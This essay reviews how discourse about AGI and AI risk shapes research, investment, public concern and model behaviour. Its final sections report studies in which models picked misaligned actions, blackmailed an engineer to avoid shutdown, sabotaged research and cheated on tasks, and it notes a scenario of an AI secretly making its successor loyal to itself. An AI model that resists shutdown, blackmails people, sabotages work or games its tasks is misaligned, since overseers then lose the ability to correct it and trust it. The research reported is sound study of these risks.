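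AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods responds to the suspicion that researchers worried about AI were more likely to take part in its survey. About 15 percent of those invited replied, and the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or disempowerment, 5 percent, as everyone else. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it released the *FAQ* in October 2025.

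Newer surveys have used different questions, which makes it hard to tell whether opinions have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers a panel gave in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050.

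That is three years later than the date given for HLMI in 2023, even though AI had improved a great deal since then and this definition of AGI excludes physical work, allows failure at a tenth of the tasks and lets the system cost more than a person. The panel included economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than AI researchers do. The panellists were also predicting when most of them would agree that AGI existed, which might be years after a system met the definition.

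Questions about slowing AI down are just as hard to compare. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the 2023 question was milder because it was about a preferred speed rather than a policy, and it didn't single out the most advanced systems.

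### Which arguments researchers find persuasive

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested whole texts instead of single terms. They showed introductions to AI risk to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each text and how informative they found it. They preferred technical material written for people in their own field, rating Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how larger AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways highest and Joe Carlsmith's more philosophical report on existential risk from power-seeking AI lowest.

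This fits the idea that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" won readers by discussing cleaning robots. But the texts had different authors, arguments and lengths, so it's unclear how much the vocabulary affected the ratings. Gates and Burns called the study a pilot, and they measured opinions of the texts, not whether readers changed their research topics.

Agreeing on definitions would settle much of the disagreement about AI risk if experts disagreed mainly because they used words differently. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes and value judgements, then compared the optimists' premises with the pessimists' to find where they conflicted.

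The guests' disagreements about existential risk were mostly over causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, both think extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to find countermeasures to dangerous AI as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy argues that an extinction leaves no second chance. Definitions and values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as real human connection.

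This is evidence against the view that the dispute over AI risk is mainly about words. However, speakers left about 40 percent of their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues also studied what people said in public, which may differ from the reasons that first convinced them.

### How the public reacts to names

The clearest experiments on names tested ordinary people's reactions to ordinary software. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues gave automated decision-making systems different names, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "computer program". In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected people's perceptions of the systems, such as how complex they seemed, and their evaluations, such as how much they trusted them. Langer and colleagues warned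 that experiments on trust in AI might produce different results only because they used different names for the system.

Metaphors can have a similar effect. Anthis and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers described a chatbot as something else, such as a toddler or a trained professional, to see how warm and competent people found it. In one such experiment, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had a person secretly play the chatbot, so that its real ability stayed at a human level. People were more attracted to a chatbot whose description suggested high competence, but after using one, they rated it better if its description had suggested low competence. An impressive name may therefore attract customers to a company's product but leave them less satisfied after they use it.

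No published experiment seems to have given people one description of a future machine and changed only whether it was called "AGI" or "superintelligence". The American government's switch to "super intelligence" would be an obvious subject for such an experiment. Langer's results make it plausible that the name would affect trust or alarm, but they don't show that it would affect support for a ban, let alone a scientist's choice of problem.

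### The charge of crowding out

Critics of talk about AGI and extinction often worry less about how it affects people's perception of a machine than about what it distracts them from. Roytburg and Miller describe a version of this distraction argument in which a focus on unlikely catastrophes draws attention, talent and money away from the harms AI already causes, many of which fall on marginalised groups.

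In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue more broadly that a group of overlapping movements supplies much of the motivation for building AGI. "TESCREAL" stands for these movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres also argue that the movements' values go back to Anglo-American eugenics, which ranked people by supposed intelligence. In their view, the builders of AGI talk about safety and the benefit of humanity while concentrating power and making systems that harm marginalised people.

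Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. They say nobody can adequately test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test against. They recommend building systems for specific tasks, which engineers can test. This is a serious objection to promises of "safe AGI", though developers can still test a general model for particular dangers, as OpenAI did with Astra's ability to break into computers.

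The historical argument may help explain why certain people wanted to build a superhuman mind, but it is a weaker guide to what is dangerous, because a warning about such a machine could be correct whatever its origins. The bundle also includes people who disagree about what to do. Kurzweil has welcomed the merger of people and machines, while Yudkowsky now wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

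Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, apply the critique to racism against Black people. They argue that the usual definition of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". His statement is good evidence that some prominent people rank extinction above present harms. Showing that talk of extinction crowds out work on present harms would also require evidence that this work would have received more attention or money if people had talked less about extinction.

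### Headlines and public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The participants then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

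Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. If people had a limited capacity for worry, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

The AI researchers in the 2023 survey had similar priorities. Of eleven possible dangers, the spread of false information worried the most researchers, and 86 percent said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the survey did not vary what they had read, so it shows only that many researchers take both kinds of danger seriously.

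Hoes and Gilardi's result is strong evidence of how headlines affect people's stated worries in the short term, but years of news coverage might have a different effect. Editors with limited space also have to choose between stories, even if readers could worry about both. The headlines differed in content as well as vocabulary, so the experiments don't show the effect of the word "superintelligence" by itself.

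### What researchers publish

Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, for *AI safety for everyone* (2025). They found much work on practical problems with present systems, such as inputs designed to fool a model. They worried that equating safety with existential risk could put off researchers who work on the same problems for other reasons. Their review is evidence against the idea that safety research is mostly about extinction, but it can't show how much research on discrimination there would have been otherwise.

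Silva and Oduro provide the most detailed figures on that question. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and as ethics research if it was mainly about the harms AI does to people and groups.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
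|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Safety as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| Ethics as a share of safety and ethics together | 90% | 49% |

The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and their share of all papers didn't fall, which could suggest that safety research didn't crowd out ethics research. But the last row could suggest that it did, because ethics fell from nearly all of the combined ethics and safety research to just under half. These figures don't show what would have happened without the growth in safety research. Ethics research might have grown faster, or the same publicity about AI might have helped both fields. Safety papers rose from 160 to 580 between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT made language models famous and much easier to study.

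Even under this fairly narrow definition, few safety papers were about catastrophes. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers were mainly about deceptive models, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or keeping control of an untrustworthy system. A paper's topic doesn't reveal its author's motive, though, because a researcher may study interpretability out of fear of extinction.

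The evidence that the two vocabularies separate related work is stronger. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others studied harm from safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that treat speakers of African American English unfairly. An engineer who searched only for "safety" could miss these papers. None of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

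Part of this pattern follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions, which assigned research on bias in language models to ethics unless it was mainly about the safety of advanced models. But they recorded the vocabulary for racial harm separately, so that result doesn't depend on how they sorted the papers. They read only the abstracts, however, so they would have missed any discussion of race later in a paper.

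### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller's "Mind the Gap!" counted almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, whereas Silva and Oduro counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over much the same years. The counts differ largely because Roytburg and Miller classified more work on robustness and on explaining models' decisions as safety. Claims about how fast one field is overtaking the other therefore depend partly on what "safety" covers.

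Some of the co-authorship figures in "Mind the Gap!" are also less striking than they look. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88 percent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics research, which suggests a fragile connection, but the figure was still 86 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors, whatever they work on. The separation is clearer in another test, in which 17 percent of safety–ethics author pairs were linked within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

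Separation between two fields doesn't mean that one is crowding out the other. They could both grow without collaborating, or compete for the same grants while sharing authors. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of whether researchers read each other's work, since they may regularly cite results from the other field without ever writing a paper with its members. Roytburg and Miller chose not to measure citations because citations are a noisier sign of collaboration.

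None of these studies measured funding, where crowding out would be easiest to recognise. A foundation can move its whole budget from fairness to extinction risk without any change in public opinion, and the number of papers may take years to change. To detect crowding out, researchers would need records of what funders paid for before and after they adopted the language of AGI or existential risk, and of what unsuccessful applicants did next.

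Headlines and paper counts also don't measure effects on company rules. Silva and Oduro note that most AI developers' frameworks for catastrophic risks set thresholds for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and NVIDIA's framework sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an independent ethics committee. Other companies may deal with discrimination under separate policies, but a model that treats Black users worse would not trigger the safeguards in their main safety frameworks.

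## When talk about AI changes AI

Talk about AGI and superintelligence might also change AI itself. Merton's bank failed because depositors believed a rumour, and a forecast of AGI could likewise come true because people who believe it build AGI or pay others to. Talk can also affect AI in a way it can't affect a bank, because language models learn from text, including text about how AI behaves.

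### Warnings that recruited builders

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable took the subject seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot read the tweet as retaliation, because Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's approaching doom, but that motive would not make his claims false.

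Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, where Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Thiel was already funding the conference (LittleSis). Hassabis then used a party at Thiel's house to talk to him about chess, telling him that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces have the same value (Business Insider, *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding*, 2023). Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

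People who feared AGI introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, but nothing suggests that their fear persuaded him to invest. Hassabis recalled in June 2026 that his pitch to investors was a promise to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else" (McDowell (2026)). Another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography says that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so contrarian. Legg did share the fear, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century, but he was already trying to build it. DeepMind might also have found another investor, perhaps later and for less money.

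The evidence about OpenAI is better, because its founders gave fear as a reason at the time. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. From there the steps are fairly clear:

1. Altman and Musk, both worried about superhuman AI, concluded that it was coming anyway.
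2. They started a rival to Google, which by then owned DeepMind, and hired leading researchers.
3. OpenAI built ever larger language models and released ChatGPT in November 2022.
4. Google, which had kept a similar chatbot away from the public, rushed to compete.

Some of OpenAI's staff left over their own worries about safety and direction, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, now another leading developer. A warning that companies might race carelessly to AGI therefore contributed to the founding of more companies trying to build it.

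Nobody knows how much faster AI advanced as a result. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and owed nothing to the Summits. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Chips were getting cheaper throughout. OpenAI probably brought forward the public release of capable chatbots, perhaps by a year or two, and made the competition fiercer, but this is a guess about what would have happened without it. The founders may also have had motives beyond the one they stated. A mission to save humanity helps with recruiting, and some of them may have wanted to build AGI anyway.

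Altman and Musk picked up the warning as readers and friends of people who worried about AI. Later recruits could follow a more regular path. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that grew out of effective altruism and research on existential risk, and that sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read about superintelligence on a forum, take advice from a careers charity, win a prize or fellowship from a funder with similar views, and end up at an AI company or in government. At each stage, other people judge the student's work partly in the community's terms. In its 2023 essay contest, for instance, Open Philanthropy asked entrants how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by 2043. Entrants could argue that "AGI" was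 a confused concept, but they still had to answer a question about it.

Ahmed and colleagues show how terms pass from one cohort to the next, but not that the recruits sped up AI. Many recruits went into safety work that might have slowed it down. Most sciences also train newcomers in their own vocabulary and fund them to use it.

On MacKenzie's scale, the warnings were "effective", since people acted on them and changed the industry. They were arguably "Barnesian" too, but only in their prediction of a competitive race, which became more accurate when people who believed the warnings joined the race. The predicted catastrophe has not happened, and the warnings might yet make it less likely.

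### Promises that make AGI look inevitable

DeepMind's pitch belongs to a larger pattern, in which promises of AGI bring in money and the money makes AGI more likely. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype". Ordinary hype is about something expected soon and lasts until the product disappoints, whereas deep hype is about transforming civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise now. It draws on uncertainty about what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and what it would be worth. Such uncertainty can attract venture capitalists, who are used to companies with no profits and a small chance of enormous growth. The argument rests on public statements by people who promote AGI, so it explains why the promise appeals better than it shows which investments depended on it.

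Fisher and Severini describe how belief in AGI can reinforce itself. Someone who thinks AGI is coming and will be transformative has a strong reason to build it first, and rivals who see the effort have a reason to hurry too. They think this belief rests on views about history as much as on technical knowledge. The historian Henry Adams reached a similar conclusion in the 1900s, before computers existed, when he extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

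A worked example shows how the pressure can affect even a company that cares only about safety. Suppose it thinks of itself as careful and of its rival as careless, and estimates the risk of catastrophe as follows:

| | Rival builds AGI | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company joins | 15% | 10% |
| Company holds back | 20% | 0% |

If the company is 90 percent sure that its rival will go ahead, holding back leaves a risk of 18 percent and joining leaves 14.5 percent, so it joins. If it is only 50 percent sure, holding back leaves 10 percent and joining leaves 12.5 percent, so it holds back. It joins once it is more than two-thirds sure. Telling both companies that AGI is inevitable can therefore push each into building it, even though both would prefer that nobody did. The numbers are invented, and a company that also wants profits would join at a lower level of confidence.

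Governments can fall into the same trap. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the dangers of race rhetoric from those of a real race. A real race tempts developers to skimp on safety, and its winner may hold dangerous power. But the rhetoric can do damage before any race exists, because it encourages people to see others as enemies and makes cooperation harder. In 1960, for example, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist, and both countries built many more missiles during the decade. Trump used the same kind of language when he said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, although American and Chinese companies really are competing.

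Company leaders can make AGI sound inevitable without mentioning a race. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which has about 1,000 words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which has about ten times as many. Altman is brief and prophetic, while Amodei hedges and goes through one scientific field after another. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

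- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then predicts the future.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history, or as something morally required.
- The writer admits real risks, but inside an optimistic story.
- The writer's own company is central to the story, though the essay doesn't present it as a business.

Barkett's main concern is that the essays hardly mention slower development, or development under other institutions, and so don't argue against them. The two companies compete and have reasons to sound different, so Barkett attributes the similarity to the position they share. This is plausible but hard to establish from two essays by people who used to work together, and Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may have contributed. Comparing them with essays by the heads of, say, fusion or biotechnology companies would help show whether the moves are peculiar to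 AGI. Barkett does not study whether readers were persuaded.

Such talk has since become bolder. By August 2026 Hassabis had said that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported. Discussing whether to start the singularity seems less useful if it has already begun.

Critics can strengthen a promise too. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a promoter's claims at face value but replaces the benefits with horrors. For example, a critic who warns that a company's product will soon control everyone's mind accepts the company's claims about the product's power. Some people applied the idea to the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, because warning that a product could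 end the world implies that it is impressive. Less than two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for action and cited the developers' alarm. Fisher and Severini object that he presented experts as agreeing when the field was divided.

Vinsel objects to critics who repeat claims without checking them. This objection is weaker against Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades and left Google in the same month he signed. It also doesn't show whether a warning is true, because a real danger would make the product sound powerful too.

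The best reply to all these studies is that investors were also responding to results. DeepMind's founders used much the same language in 2010 as in 2014, but Google bought the company after neural networks had transformed image recognition and DeepMind's program had learned to play Atari games. Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and had tens of millions of users. Customers now pay OpenAI about $50 billion a year for work that its models already do. Goertzel's circle used the term "AGI" and made the same promise in the mid-2000s but struggled to raise money, which suggests that the promise alone was not enough to attract investors.

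Promises probably matter most before there are results to measure. Thiel invested in DeepMind in 2010 but had stopped by late 2012, finding further investment too expensive and too mainstream. By then other investors had results to look at. AI companies still rely on promises to raise the money that their revenue doesn't cover, and OpenAI lost an estimated $9 billion in 2025. This route is therefore "effective", and it is "Barnesian" to the extent that money raised on a forecast of AGI pays for the research that fulfils it. But unlike Merton's bank, which needed its depositors' confidence every day, today's models would go on writing software if everyone stopped believing in AGI.

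### Text about dangerous AI as training data

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, some of it about AI, from film plots to papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. In March 2025, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models may become more likely to adopt such goals.

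Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which makes it far smaller than leading models. Each read about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The versions differed only in what they read about AI:

- The baseline read ordinary web text.
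- For the filtered version, Tice and colleagues removed documents that contained words from a list of AI topics and fictional evil machines, about 9 percent of the initial data, and replaced them with more of the rest.
- The "misaligned" version read the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- The "aligned" version read the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

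The invented documents imitated research papers, news reports, textbooks and science fiction. Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a short situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. That question came from a passage in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about superintelligence. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

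| Version | Misaligned choices where documents matched the questions | Misaligned choices on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour worked strikingly well. The bad stories did much less, and their effect did not spread to the other questions. They took the model from choosing the misaligned action slightly less than half the time to choosing it about half the time, which is the rate expected by chance. The filtered version suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, friendly or hostile, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of warnings alone.

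Before selling a model, companies train it further to act as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same post-training, using example conversations and answers ranked by people or models. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the aligned version.

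But the version trained on the bad stories now behaved better than the baseline. Early exposure may have given it a clearer representation of bad behaviour, which post-training could suppress more easily. When Tice and colleagues added the bad documents late in the initial training, however, some of the harm survived post-training. Good documents also worked when added late. Adding them only in the last 1 percent of the initial training led to 15.2 percent misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when they were included throughout.

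These models were too weak to carry out a long task, so the study measured which action they picked when asked a short question. The study trained each version only once, because one run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. The aligned versions scored two to four points lower on average in tests of general ability. The good stories did not prevent "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing starts behaving badly in general.

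Anthropic's work on its own models also suggests that writing about AI can affect how AI behaves. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had covered ordinary chats but not situations in which a model acts through tools, so the model relied on what it had learned about AI from text. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name directly affected the model's behavior, though it was a personal name rather than a label such as "AGI".

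Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But training on conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas worked at least as well.

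The results support the idea that a model reverts to what it learned in early training, but they don't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think stories were the most likely source of the model's expectations about AI. News reports presented this as fact, and Silicon Canals (2026) had to publish a correction in October.

The blackmail test shows how a warning about AI can end up in a model's training data. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying the test was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". Journalists retold the story, and later models may have been trained on their accounts before taking the same test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publicity. A newer model that refuses to blackmail anyone may have better values,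 or it may recognise the scenario.

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than the text it was first trained on, and that this gap will grow as companies spend more on training by trial and error. Its main evidence is an experiment in which Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the difference.

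Tice and colleagues' later study partly supports both sides. Post-training undid the effect of bad stories included throughout the model's initial training, as AI Futures Project would expect, but the effect of good stories lasted. Both experiments used far less post-training than a leading model gets. No one has published a full repeat of Tice and colleagues' experiment on a leading model, so how far the effect carries over is unknown.

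The word "superintelligence" could affect how AI behaves in a way it hasn't so far. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a concern of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that the problem may get much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AI. Text about superintelligence often describes machines that escape and take over, while most text about helpful assistants is mild. A simple test would be to tell a model that it is "an AI assistant" in one version of a scenario and "a superintelligence" in an otherwise identical version. The American government's new terminology might weaken the association if enough official pages use "super intelligence" for ordinary software such as spam filters.

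Almost nobody in this debate wants people to stop discussing the danger. Turner added a notice to his post saying that the remedy is for companies to change how they train AI, since self-censorship would hardly affect the trillions of other tokens in the training data. AI Futures Project agrees, and adds that if bad stories can make AI worse, good stories should make it better. One of the sceptics later supported a $5,000 grant for about 5,000 novels by Aaron Silverbook in which AI goes well. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* mentions the grant, and Tice and colleagues used stories by Silverbook in some of their experiments.

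This is the only route for which researchers have changed the text, kept the rest fixed and measured the result. The stories about good AI were "Barnesian", meaning that they made the model more like the AI they described. The stories about bad AI had the same effect before post-training, but only weakly. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout was less like the AI they described than the baseline was, which looks like counterperformativity.

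### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When people heed a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, as in Merton's "suicidal prophecy", the person who gave the warning can look foolish.

Before 2000, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax. They had some evidence, because countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. But engineers had found and fixed real faults, and countries that started late could buy software that others had already repaired. Distinguishing a prevented disaster from an imaginary one requires this sort of comparison, and even then the danger may turn out to have been real but exaggerated.

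In February 2019 OpenAI said that its language model GPT-2 might help people produce fake news and spam, and it held back the largest version. It released that version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders had already built similar models by then, and the full release did no obvious great harm. This is more likely because GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous than because OpenAI's caution gave others time to prepare.

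It is harder to tell whether warnings of a sudden jump in AI's abilities have made one less likely. OpenAI has long defended releasing models in stages, partly as a way to give society time to adapt, and if takeoff stays gradual, people who warned of a jump could take some credit. But companies also release models in stages to win customers, so they might have done the same without the warnings.

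Anyone whose prediction fails can defend it by saying that it would have come true without their warning. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, already accuse people who expect AI to destroy humanity of telling stories that no evidence could refute. This defence makes that problem worse unless someone said beforehand what would happen without precautions and what early signs to expect.

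Researchers can sometimes test a warning about AI instead of waiting to see whether it comes true. The year 2000 couldn't be repeated, but a developer can train two copies of a small model, one without a safeguard, and count how often each misbehaves in a sealed test. If the unprotected copy behaves just as well, the warning was probably wrong about models of that kind. If only the unprotected copy misbehaves, a release without incidents is evidence that the safeguard worked.
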